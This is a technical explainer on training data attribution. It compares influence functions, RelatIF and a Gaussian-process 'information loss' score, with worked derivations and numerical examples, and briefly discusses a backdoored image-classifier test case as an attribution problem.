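# Attributing Model Predictions to Training Data by the Information a Subset Carries

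## Tracing a prediction to training examples: the background

Training data attribution identifies the training examples responsible for a machine learning model's behaviour on a particular input. For example, if an image classifier labels a photograph as a deer, an attribution method returns the training photographs on which that label most depends. Engineers use these lists to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to decide which data to keep. The lists could also support payments to people whose work went into a model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for explanations in a network's internal workings.

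*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) separates three choices involved in every attribution method: the behaviour to explain, the training examples or groups that can receive credit, and the measure of influence that scores them. The third choice is the subject here. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) proposes scoring a set of training examples by how much a prediction's uncertainty, under a Bayesian stand-in for the model, increases when the set is removed. This measure differs from an older definition based on retraining and from the approximations to it.

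### The counterfactual definition

Let $D$ be the full training set, made up of $N$ examples $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its label, and let $S$ be a subset of $D$. The query, $x_*$, is the input whose prediction one wants to explain. Training on $D$ yields parameters $\hat\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training again by the same procedure on $D \setminus S$, the training set with $S$ withheld, yields parameters $\hat\theta_{\setminus S}$. Write $\ell_*(\theta)$ for the loss at the query, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label $y_*$. The counterfactual score of $S$ is then

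$$\mathcal{I}(S; x_*) = \ell_*(\hat\theta_{\setminus S}) - \ell_*(\hat\theta).$$

A positive score means the model does worse on the query without $S$, so $S$ was helping. If the correct label is unknown, one can compare the two models' outputs instead of their losses. When $S$ holds a single example, the score is the leave-one-out effect.

This is rarely practical to compute. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, scoring every example separately takes $N$ retrainings, and modern training sets have millions of examples or more. Training also starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, and comparing a single pair of runs mixes the effect of $S$ with chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat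 the counterfactual as a comparison between two distributions of outcomes. In their one-dimensional regression example, removing one training point moves the average prediction most, while removing another changes the distribution most. Removing the second point moves the average only modestly but makes the retrained models' predictions vary much more, which a score based on the average alone would miss.

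Finding the $M$ examples that matter most together is harder still, because it requires maximising $\mathcal{I}(S; x_*)$ over all subsets of size $M$, and the number of those grows very quickly. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, calculate that checking every set of 10 examples out of 100 would take roughly 200 days at one microsecond per set, and sets of 11 would take about four and a half years. For a neural network, each check would take far longer than a microsecond because it requires a training run. Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast exact search for regression estimates where the effect of removing a set is a ratio of two sums, but the effect of retraining a neural network doesn't have that form. Even for linear regression, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, note that a close variant of the problem is NP-hard, which means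 that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

### Influence functions

The usual way to avoid retraining is the influence function, which Hampel developed in robust statistics in 1974 and Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017. This method calculates how the trained parameters would change if one training example were given slightly less weight, then extrapolates to removing the example entirely.

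Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on training example $z_i$ and $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$ for the average that training minimises. Lowering the weight of example $z_m$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ changes the objective to $L(\theta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\ell_m(\theta)$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ the example has gone. Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the changed objective. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the parameters, is zero:

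$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) - \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla \ell_m(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$\theta'(0) = \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta),$$

where $H = \nabla^2 L(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the training loss curves around the solution. The chain rule carries this shift in the parameters over to the query, and a straight-line step from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = 1$ completes the estimate:

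$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(\{z_m\}; x_*) = \frac{1}{N}\, \nabla \ell_*(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_m(\hat\theta).$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the direction in which the training example was pulling the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that pull into a movement, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat. The gradient at the query turns the movement into a change in loss. One trained model is enough for all of it. (Many papers increase the weight of the example instead of lowering it, and their formula carries a minus sign.)

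The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it has a single minimum, and that the model has reached that minimum. Neural networks meet neither condition, because their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions and engineers usually stop training before convergence. As a result, $H$ may have no inverse. A common fix is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian without negative curvature, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The damping term $\lambda$ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse.

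This repair also changes what the formula estimates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) restates a 2022 result that the damped formula estimates the effect of changing an example's weight and re-optimising the model while keeping its parameters close to where training stopped. Retraining from scratch may well give a different answer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a more favourable reading. Under certain assumptions, which do not include convexity, they derive influence functions as the limit, for long training, of unrolled differentiation, a more compute-intensive method that differentiates through every step of an actual training run.

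Extrapolation introduces its own error even in linear regression, where all the assumptions hold. Hu and colleagues show that the true effect of removing one point equals the influence estimate divided by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line towards itself. When $h = 0.5$, the influence function gives half the true effect. It underestimates the effect most for unusual points, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

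### Sets of examples and the near-duplicate problem

Repeating the derivation for a whole subset changes only one thing. The gradient of a single example gives way to a sum of gradients, and the score of the set becomes the sum of its members' scores:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(S; x_*) = \sum_{z_i \in S} \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(\{z_i\}; x_*).$$

A score of this kind is additive, so finding the best subset is trivial. One scores each example once, sorts the list and takes the top $M$. The same sorted list works for every $M$. However, the sum leaves out any interaction between examples.

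The rule handles near-duplicates badly. If two almost identical photographs have scores of 5.0 and 4.9, and a third, quite different one has a score of 4.0, the rule with $M = 2$ returns the two near-copies, although the second adds hardly any information to the first. Tailor and colleagues call this over-counting, and it is one of their reasons for wanting to score the set as a whole.

Whether it is wrong to pick both copies depends on the purpose, though. Someone who wants to know which examples to delete in order to change a prediction may need to delete both, because either one can do the work of the other. Here the additive score errs in the opposite direction. For linear regression, Hu and colleagues prove that removing all $c$ copies of an example has

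$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one copy, which is always more than $c$. For two copies with leverage 0.4 each, the ratio is $2 \times 0.6 / 0.2 = 6$, where addition would give 2. A pair of duplicates can therefore be the most influential pair in the data and still stand well down the list of single scores. An additive ranking can fill a short explanation with copies of one photograph and also overlook a cluster of copies that jointly holds a prediction in place.

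Conversely, removing a second point can undo part of the effect of removing the first, even when each removal on its own pushes the prediction the same way. Greedy selection can help account for such interactions by building the set one example at a time and rescoring the remaining examples after each choice. Hu and colleagues found that rescoring helps in regression and in small neural networks, but it offers no general guarantee for the removal effect. Konrad and Kuschnig construct a case with five points in which the most influential single point is not in the most influential trio. A greedy search takes that point first and cannot put it back, so it misses the trio.

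### Four methods that serve as comparisons

Four older methods recur in the experiments on information-based attribution. All of them date from before 2025.

TracIn, from 2020, takes the dot product of the gradients at the query and at a training example for each saved checkpoint of the training run, then adds up the results. Using only the final checkpoint gives a plain gradient dot product, which amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. EK-FAC influence, which Grosse and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, keeps the inverse Hessian but approximates it one layer at a time, building each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. TRAK, also from 2023, randomly projects the gradients into a space of far fewer dimensions and makes a similar curvature correction there. Representation similarity compares the network's internal activations for the query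 and the training example, usually those of the last hidden layer, and uses no gradients.

These methods often rank the same examples differently, and approximation error is only part of the reason. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, show that the methods estimate the effects of different counterfactual changes. A gradient dot product estimates the effect of one further training step on the example, whereas an influence function estimates the effect of re-optimising the whole model after a tiny change to the example's weight. To separate this difference from approximation error, Li and colleagues used regularised logistic regression on images of clothing, a model simple enough to compute accurate reference values for both effects. The two resulting rankings were almost uncorrelated. Two methods can therefore disagree even when both estimate their own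 effects correctly, and a benchmark may favour one method simply because it measures the same effect.

### Where influence methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept improving influence functions, with moderate results. The usual measure is the linear datamodelling score. To compute it, one retrains the model on many random subsets of the data, predicts each retrained model's output at the query by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset, and takes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies the inverse Hessian more accurately and reports a correlation of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. On a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, the averaged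 method scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC influence. Because the measure adds up the scores of individual examples, a method cannot score higher by capturing interactions between them, and Hu and colleagues question its use for that reason.

The scores also depend heavily on settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the damping term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the datamodelling score of one influence method. The best settings varied with the dataset and model, and checking a setting with this score requires retraining the model many times.

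The evidence on language models is more mixed. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For queries that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on a correct sentence and on a minimally altered wrong one. They then counted how many of the top ten were sentences withheld from the other model. The share reached 86% for constructions such as "There are few cars", but was at best 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was at most 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

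For facts, two thirds of the top sentences in the Wikipedia-trained model were misses that mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. A model may learn from such sentences, so a low share doesn't prove that the method is faulty. But Sindlinger and colleagues also found that BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, recovered the reflexive sentences perfectly. Their models are small by current standards, and they trained each on a single random seed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that other benchmarks conflict on whether BM25 beats gradient methods, and that redundant training text lowers attribution performance. The near-duplicate problem therefore affects language models in practice too.

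### Entropy and mutual information

A score based on information needs a way to measure uncertainty about a prediction. Entropy is the standard one. For a quantity $f$ with probability density $p$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}[f] = -\int p(f)\,\ln p(f)\,df,$$

with a sum in place of the integral when $f$ takes separate values. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $v$ the integral works out as

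$$\mathcal{H}[f] = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\, v),$$

so the entropy depends on the variance alone. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement, but neither oddity affects a difference between two entropies of the same quantity. If new data lower a Gaussian variance from $v_1$ to $v_2$, the entropy falls by $\frac{1}{2}\ln(v_1/v_2)$. Halving the variance is worth about 0.35 nats.

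Mutual information is the average fall in the entropy of one quantity when one learns another:

$$I(f; y) = \mathcal{H}[f] - \mathcal{H}[f \mid y].$$

The second term is the entropy of $f$ that remains once $y$ is known, averaged over the values $y$ might take. Mutual information is symmetric in $f$ and $y$ and is zero only when they are independent.

Assume that each label equals an underlying function plus random noise, $y = f(x) + \text{noise}$, where the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The latent prediction $f_* = f(x_*)$ is the noise-free value at the query. Uncertainty about $f_*$ is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it, but the label noise remains however much data one collects. For example, suppose a scale's readings scatter around a parcel's true weight with variance 1, and the initial uncertainty about the weight also has variance 1. After one reading the variance of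 the weight is 0.5, and after nine it is 0.1, but the tenth reading will scatter around the true weight as widely as the first did. Tailor and colleagues measure the entropy of $f_*$ and leave out the label noise, so their method credits examples for reducing epistemic uncertainty.

### Gaussian process regression

An ordinary trained network gives a single output for each input, so it has no variance from which to compute an entropy. Gaussian process regression provides this variance. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is defined mainly by its kernel $k(x, x')$, the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ before any data are observed. When the kernel value is large relative to the variances of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$, observing one greatly reduces uncertainty about the other.

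Take a set $A$ of $n$ training examples and assume a prior mean of zero. After conditioning on $A$, the latent prediction is Gaussian with mean $m(A)$ and variance $v(A)$:

$$m(A) = \mathbf{k}_{A*}^\top (\mathbf{K}_A + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{y}_A,$$

$$v(A) = k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_{A*}^\top (\mathbf{K}_A + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_{A*}.$$

In these formulas:

- $\mathbf{y}_A$ is the column of the $n$ labels in $A$;
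- $\mathbf{K}_A$ is the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between the inputs in $A$;
- $\mathbf{k}_{A*}$ is the column of kernel values between each input in $A$ and the query, and $\top$ turns it into a row;
- $k_{**} = k(x_*, x_*)$ is the variance of the latent prediction before any data;
- $\sigma^2$ is the observation noise, which the user must choose, and $\mathbf{I}$ is the $n \times n$ identity matrix.

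The second term of $v(A)$ is the reduction in variance from the data. It includes the kernel values between the training examples, through $\mathbf{K}_A$, so an exact second copy of an example reduces the variance by less than the first copy did. An additive score has no corresponding term.

In an example with one training input and one query input, both have prior variance 1, the kernel value between them is 0.8, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. If the training label is 2, the mean at the query is $0.8 / 1.25 \times 2 = 1.28$ and the variance is $1 - 0.64/1.25 = 0.488$. The entropy of the latent prediction falls by $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/0.488)$, or about 0.36 nats. If the label is $-5$ instead, the mean is $-3.2$, but the variance and the entropy reduction are the same. The variance doesn't depend on the label, so once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, a score built on $v(A)$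 gives the same credit to a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one at the same input.

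## Information loss: scoring a subset by the uncertainty its removal creates

Tailor and colleagues define the information loss of a subset $S$ at a query $x_*$ as the entropy of the latent prediction when the model lacks $S$, minus its entropy when the model has the full training set:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D].$$

Like the counterfactual score, information loss compares the full data with the data without $S$, but it compares uncertainty rather than the loss at the query. A subset can therefore have a high information loss even if removing it doesn't change the prediction itself, as long as the prediction becomes less certain.

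The score calculation withholds $S$ from the surrogate, a Gaussian process that stands in for the network, so it doesn't require retraining the network.

### A ratio of variances

Under the surrogate, the formula for Gaussian entropy reduces information loss to

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{v(D \setminus S)}{v(D)}.$$

More data can never raise the variance of a Gaussian process prediction, so the ratio is at least 1 and the score is never negative. A score of zero means that $S$ provides no information about the latent prediction beyond what the other examples provide. A loss of $L$ nats multiplies the standard deviation of the latent prediction by $e^L$, so a loss of 0.1 nats increases it by about 10% and a loss of 0.69 nats doubles it.

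Information loss is also a conditional mutual information. Write $y_S$ for the labels in $S$ and treat all the inputs as known. Then

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = I(f_*; y_S \mid y_{D \setminus S}),$$

which is the information that the labels in $S$ carry about the latent prediction for someone who already has all the other labels. The averaging over possible labels in mutual information makes no difference here, because every set of labels leaves the same Gaussian variance. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

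$$I(f_*; y_D) = I(f_*; y_{D \setminus S}) + I(f_*; y_S \mid y_{D \setminus S}).$$

The left side is the total information the training labels carry about the latent prediction. The first term on the right is the information the retained labels carry on their own, and the remainder is the information loss. An example scores low if the rest of the data largely duplicates it, however similar it is to the query.

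### The variance after a removal

Computing $v(D \setminus S)$ directly would mean inverting a new and very large matrix for every candidate subset. Tailor and colleagues derive a formula that reuses a single inverse. Let $\mathbf{K}_y = \mathbf{K}_D + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I}$ and $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{K}_y^{-1} \mathbf{k}_{D*}$. Then

$$v(D \setminus S) = v(D) + \mathbf{w}_S^\top \left( [\mathbf{K}_y^{-1}]_{SS} \right)^{-1} \mathbf{w}_S,$$

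where $\mathbf{w}_S$ keeps only the entries of $\mathbf{w}$ that belong to $S$, and $[\mathbf{K}_y^{-1}]_{SS}$ keeps only the rows and columns that belong to $S$. For a subset of $M$ examples, the new matrix to invert is just $M \times M$. The proof sorts $\mathbf{K}_y$ into blocks for the retained and withheld examples and applies the standard formula for the inverse of a partitioned matrix.

The surrogate's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, $m(D) = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{y}_D$. The matrix $([\mathbf{K}_y^{-1}]_{SS})^{-1}$ is the covariance of the labels in $S$, including noise, given only the retained examples. The added term is therefore the variance, given those examples, of $\mathbf{w}_S^\top \mathbf{y}_S$, which is the contribution of the labels in $S$ to the prediction. A subset scores highly when its labels have large weights in the prediction and are hard to predict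 from the other examples.

### Two examples with the same features

Suppose the latent prediction $f_*$ has prior variance 1, the observation noise has variance 1, and two training examples have the same features as the query. Every kernel value is then 1, and each label is a noisy reading of $f_*$. After $n$ readings, the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$ and the prediction is the sum of the labels divided by $n+1$.

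With both examples the variance is $1/3$, and with one it is $1/2$. Withholding one example therefore costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1/2}{1/3} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 1.5 \approx 0.203 \text{ nats},$$

which widens the standard deviation by about 22%. The removal formula gives the same answer. Each label has weight $1/3$, and the second label, predicted from the first, has variance $1/2$ for the latent value plus 1 for the noise. The increase in variance is $(1/3)^2 \times 3/2 = 1/6$, and $1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2$.

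If the retained and withheld examples are both labelled 1, removing the withheld one lowers the prediction from $2/3$ to $1/2$. If the withheld example is instead labelled $-1$, the two labels cancel, and removing it raises the prediction from 0 to $1/2$. The second change is three times as large as the first and in the opposite direction, but the information loss is 0.203 nats in both cases.

### The score of a single example

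For a subset with one member, the score has a simple closed form. Let $x$ be the input of the example, and let $v_x$ be the variance of $f(x)$ after conditioning on all of $D$. Let $c$ be the covariance between $f(x)$ and $f_*$, again after conditioning on $D$, so that $c$ measures how far the two values still rise and fall together once all the data are in. Standard Gaussian process algebra links these quantities to the removal formula. The weight on the example's label is $c/\sigma^2$, and the diagonal entry of $\mathbf{K}_y^{-1}$ for the example is $(\sigma^2 - v_x)/\sigma^4$. Substituting both gives

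$$v(D \setminus \{x\}) = v(D) + \frac{c^2}{\sigma^2 - v_x},$$

and therefore

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\{x\}; x_*) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \left( 1 + \frac{c^2}{v(D)\,(\sigma^2 - v_x)} \right).$$

The denominator is always positive because the data include the example's own label, a measurement of $f(x)$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, which alone makes $v_x$ less than $\sigma^2$. In the two-example model, $c$, $v_x$ and $v(D)$ all equal $1/3$, and the formula again gives $\frac{1}{2}\ln 1.5$.

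The score squares the covariance, so it has no sign. Two examples receive equal credit if their latent values' covariances with the query's have the same magnitude, even if one is positive and the other negative. Influence scores, by contrast, separate "proponents", which lower the loss at the query, from "opponents", which raise it.

### Influence functions and the residual

Removing an example from a Bayesian regression model shifts the prediction and increases its variance. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows why these two effects can differ. Deleting an example means dividing its likelihood out of the posterior, the distribution over the model's parameters given the data. For a Gaussian posterior, this means subtracting one term from the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) and another from the precision matrix multiplied by the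 mean. In linear regression, the example's label appears only in the second term, so it can affect how the prediction shifts but not how much its variance increases.

For regularised linear regression, Nickl and colleagues give the exact shift. When an example is removed, the prediction at its own input changes by the example's residual multiplied by the variance of that prediction without the example. The residual $e_x$ is the fitted value minus the label. Carried over to the query, with the notation above, the result sits neatly beside the change in variance:

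$$m(D \setminus \{x\}) - m(D) = \frac{c\, e_x}{\sigma^2 - v_x}, \qquad v(D \setminus \{x\}) - v(D) = \frac{c \cdot c}{\sigma^2 - v_x}.$$

The two expressions differ in one factor. The shift in the prediction multiplies the covariance by the residual, and the growth in variance multiplies the covariance by itself. Nickl and colleagues conclude that a model is most sensitive to examples on which it is uncertain and makes large errors. Information loss depends on the uncertainty but not on the errors.

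An influence function is the first-order version of the expression on the left. It replaces $\sigma^2 - v_x$ with $\sigma^2$, and if the behaviour of interest is the squared loss at the query, it also multiplies by the query's own residual $e_*$. The estimate of the change in loss is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IF}}(\{x\}; x_*) = \frac{e_* \, c \, e_x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The covariance here is multiplied by two residuals, one for the training example and one for the query. Mislabelled training examples usually have large residuals, which explains why influence methods often rank them near the top.

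### RelatIF and the normalised influence score

In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) tried to correct this tendency. They observed that the most influential examples were often outliers or mislabelled, and that the same few appeared for very different queries. Such examples change the whole model, and with it almost every prediction. RelatIF therefore looks for the example whose reweighting changes the loss at the query the most, while limiting the resulting change to the model to a fixed small amount.

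If the limit on the change to the model applies to the length of the parameter change, the solution divides each influence score by that length. If it applies to the expected squared change in loss over the model's own predicted labels, the solution divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence, which is the example's influence on its own loss. Both solutions rank examples by the cosine of the angle between two vectors instead of by their inner product, so the lengths of the vectors do not affect the ranking.

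Tailor and colleagues show how close the self-influence version comes to information loss. Assume a single output, and replace the Hessian with its Gauss–Newton approximation. The gradient of an example's loss is then its residual times its feature vector, so influence is proportional to $e_* c\, e_x$ and self-influence to $e_x^2 v_x$. Dividing by the square roots of both self-influences, the example's and the query's, leaves

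$$\operatorname{sign}(e_* e_x)\, \frac{c}{\sqrt{v(D)\, v_x}}.$$

The sizes of the residuals cancel, but their signs remain, because the square root of $e_x^2$ is the absolute value of $e_x$. Those signs depend on the labels, so Tailor and colleagues are not quite right to write the cancellation as complete and call RelatIF label-independent. Without the residuals' signs, the sign of $c$ would show only whether the two latent values tend to move together, not whether the example helps or harms the prediction.

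The table illustrates the differences using the two-example model. The query's correct label and the retained example's label are both 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

| | Withheld label is 1 | Withheld label is $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with both examples | 0.667 | 0 |
| Prediction after removal | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Actual change in loss at the query | +0.069 | −0.375 |
| Influence estimate of that change | +0.037 | −0.333 |
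| RelatIF, normalised as above | +1 | −1 |
| Information loss (nats) | 0.203 | 0.203 |

The influence function underestimates both effects, but it shows that the wrong label is harmful and has by far the larger effect. RelatIF shows the direction of the effects but not their difference in size, and information loss shows neither.

#### Examples in sparse regions

RelatIF and information loss also treat isolated examples in opposite ways. Write $\rho$ for the correlation $c / \sqrt{v(D)\, v_x}$, the size of which RelatIF reports, and let $h = v_x/\sigma^2$, which is the example's leverage in the surrogate. The single-example score then becomes

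$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(\{x\}; x_*) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \left( 1 + \rho^2\, \frac{h}{1-h} \right).$$

Information loss is thus a function of the squared RelatIF score multiplied by a factor that grows with leverage. For instance, let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $v(D) = 0.2$, and take two examples with $c = 0.1$. One is in a well-covered region, with $v_x = 0.1$, and the other is more isolated, with $v_x = 0.5$. Their RelatIF scores are 0.71 and 0.32, but their information losses are 0.027 and 0.048 nats, so the two measures rank them in opposite orders.

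Whether information loss avoids outliers depends on what makes them unusual. An example can be an outlier because its label is wrong or because few other inputs resemble it. Information loss ignores residuals, so it removes the advantage that influence functions give to wrong labels. However, it gives isolated inputs extra credit if they are correlated with the query, because no other training example can supply the same information. RelatIF removes the advantage for both kinds of outlier.

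The experiments on RelatIF support only part of the case for information loss, because they don't show how much of the improvement over plain influence came from cancelling the residuals, which information loss also does, and how much came from penalising isolated examples, which it doesn't. Barshan and colleagues used each method to pick the top five training images for each of 10,000 test images, using a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Plain influence returned only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.51. RelatIF returned more than 26,000 distinct images, with an average probability above 0.9. In a test on handwritten digits, they removed the top-ranked example for each of 100 queries and retrained the model. Removing RelatIF's choice changed the loss at the query by about 0.0085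 on average, about a fifth less than the 0.0106 for influence, but moved the parameters only roughly a tenth as far.

### The argument for leaving labels out

According to Tailor and colleagues, the criterion "credits examples for resolving predictive uncertainty rather than label noise". The argument behind this claim has three premises:

- attribution should credit an example for removing uncertainty about the prediction;
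- random error in a label should earn no credit;
- the variance of the latent prediction measures the removal of uncertainty and ignores the error in the labels.

#### Credit for removing uncertainty

The premise is reasonable if one wants to know what made a prediction secure. In Mlodozeniec and colleagues' regression example, removing one point mainly made the retrained models disagree. A score based on variance is suited to finding such points, provided the surrogate's variance tracks the disagreement between retrained networks. However, the surrogate's variance comes from a prior and an assumed noise level, and its definition doesn't guarantee that it tracks this disagreement.

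People more often use attribution to find out why the model gave one output and not another. In the two-example model, the label of $-1$ makes the prediction 0 instead of 0.5. A full explanation has to include that label, which information loss can't capture.

Some of the mismatch comes from the idea's history in active learning, where measures of information gain are standard for deciding which inputs to label next. David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* sets out criteria for choosing measurements by how informative they are expected to be. In active learning the labels don't exist yet, so these criteria can't use their values. In attribution, every label is known and the model has already trained on it, so leaving the labels out is a choice that needs its own justification.

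#### No credit for label noise

Giving equal credit to examples with equal inputs is sensible if their labels differ from the truth only by independent random error. For example, when parcels are weighed on the same scale, a reading that is 0.8 too high is no more informative than one that is 0.1 too high. An influence function would still assign more influence to the worse reading, because its residual is larger.

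Errors in real training data are often not of this kind, and an error can be what caused a prediction. Suppose ten training examples share the query's features, with the same prior variance and noise as before. Nine are labelled 1 and one is mislabelled $-1$. The prediction is $8/11$, or 0.73. Deleting the mislabelled example raises it to 0.9, while deleting one of the others lowers it to 0.7. The first change is more than six times the second, so an engineer looking for the bad label would find it at once from the residuals. All ten examples have the same information loss, $\frac{1}{2}\ln(11/10)$ or 0.048 nats, so this score cannot identify the mislabelled one.

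Barshan and colleagues accept this point about their own method. They argue that end users want typical examples as explanations, but that a data scientist with a spurious dataset may well want to see the influence list too. In their test on surnames, the model correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. RelatIF returned Russian names that also ended in "kov", which better illustrate the pattern behind the answer. Influence returned Russian names that the model had wrongly classified as Japanese, which are a better guide to where the model fails.

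Deliberate tampering is a harder case for the premise. Tailor and colleagues test their method on a backdoor attack, stamping a small black-and-white pattern on some training images and changing their labels, for example from cat to deer. The trained network then labels any cat with the pattern as a deer. The false labels are the whole reason for that prediction, so an investigation of it should not dismiss them as noise. Information loss can still rank the tampered images highly, because they share the pattern with the query and the network has learned to respond to it, but the score gives no evidence that their labels are false.

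#### What the variance measures

With a fixed kernel and a fixed noise level, the variance does not depend on the labels. *Regression*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Rasmussen and Williams, describes this as a property of the Gaussian distribution. It is not true of uncertainty in general, and it does not follow from the definition of information loss, which is only a difference between two entropies.

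Another possible assumption is a Student-t process, which is also a distribution over functions but has heavier tails than a Gaussian process, so it allows more extreme values. *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani, 2014) points out that its predictive covariances depend on the observed labels. According to *Upgrading from Gaussian Processes to Student's-T Processes* (2018), the variance is lower than the Gaussian one when $\mathbf{y}^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} \mathbf{y}$ is less than the number of observations, and higher when it is more.

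With the noise counted as part of the kernel, the quantity in the two-example model is $2/3$ when both labels are 1, and 2 when they are 1 and $-1$. Because there are two observations, the labels leave less variance than they would under a Gaussian process when they agree, and the same variance when they disagree. Removing the second label leaves the same variance in both cases, because the retained label is always 1. The second label therefore has a larger information loss when it agrees with the first than when it contradicts it. The equal scores of 0.203 nats come from the Gaussian surrogate, and a different surrogate would give the two cases different scores.

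Tailor and colleagues chose the Gaussian version for simplicity. They treat classification as regression on numerical targets and use the regression variance whatever loss the network was trained with. With a surrogate built for classification, the variance would depend more on the labels. In logistic regression, for instance, each training example adds to the precision in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of one of the classes. The fitted probabilities depend on the labels, so the variance would too.

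The division between signal and noise also depends on the model. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generate data from a smooth function with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fit them with kernels that assume different degrees of smoothness. The estimated noise level is 0.00005 with a kernel that allows rapid wiggles and 0.89 with one that allows only slow changes. Under the correct kernel, two neighbouring points with different labels count as noisy readings of much the same value, while under the wiggly one they are evidence of a sharp turn in the function. MacKay was referring to this sort of dependence when he wrote that his criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this might be their main weakness.

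### Where the labels come back in

Even with a Gaussian surrogate, the scores are independent of the labels only once the kernel, the output to explain and the noise level are fixed, and the labels affect all three.

The labels affect information loss most through the kernel. Tailor and colleagues build it from tangent features, the gradients of the trained network's output with respect to its parameters. Because the network was trained on the labels, they helped determine which inputs it treats as similar. Changing many labels and retraining the network would change the features and every information loss, but changing a label without retraining would have no effect.

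The withheld examples also affect the features. The calculation removes $S$ from the regression, but the network that supplied the features was trained on all of $D$, including $S$. In the backdoor case, the surrogate without the tampered images still has features that respond to the pattern, so a stamped cat is an unfamiliar input and its uncertainty is high. A network retrained without those images would probably never learn such features, and might label the cat correctly with full confidence. In that case, information loss would identify the right examples but misrepresent the effect of removing them.

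A classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Tailor and colleagues need a single output for their surrogate, and in two of their three experiments they use the logit of the query's correct class, which makes the scores depend on the query's label. In their test of how predictions change when the top-ranked examples are removed, they also restrict the candidates to training examples with the same label as the query, so a near-copy of the query with a wrong label can't appear in the list.

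Tailor and colleagues treat the observation noise $\sigma^2$ as a tuning parameter, with candidate values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^6$, rather than estimating it from the data as one can in a textbook regression. For the removal test, they choose the value that performs best on held-out queries, measured by how much the classifier's margin changes after the removal. This selects for useful rankings, so the chosen value may be far from the actual noise in the labels.

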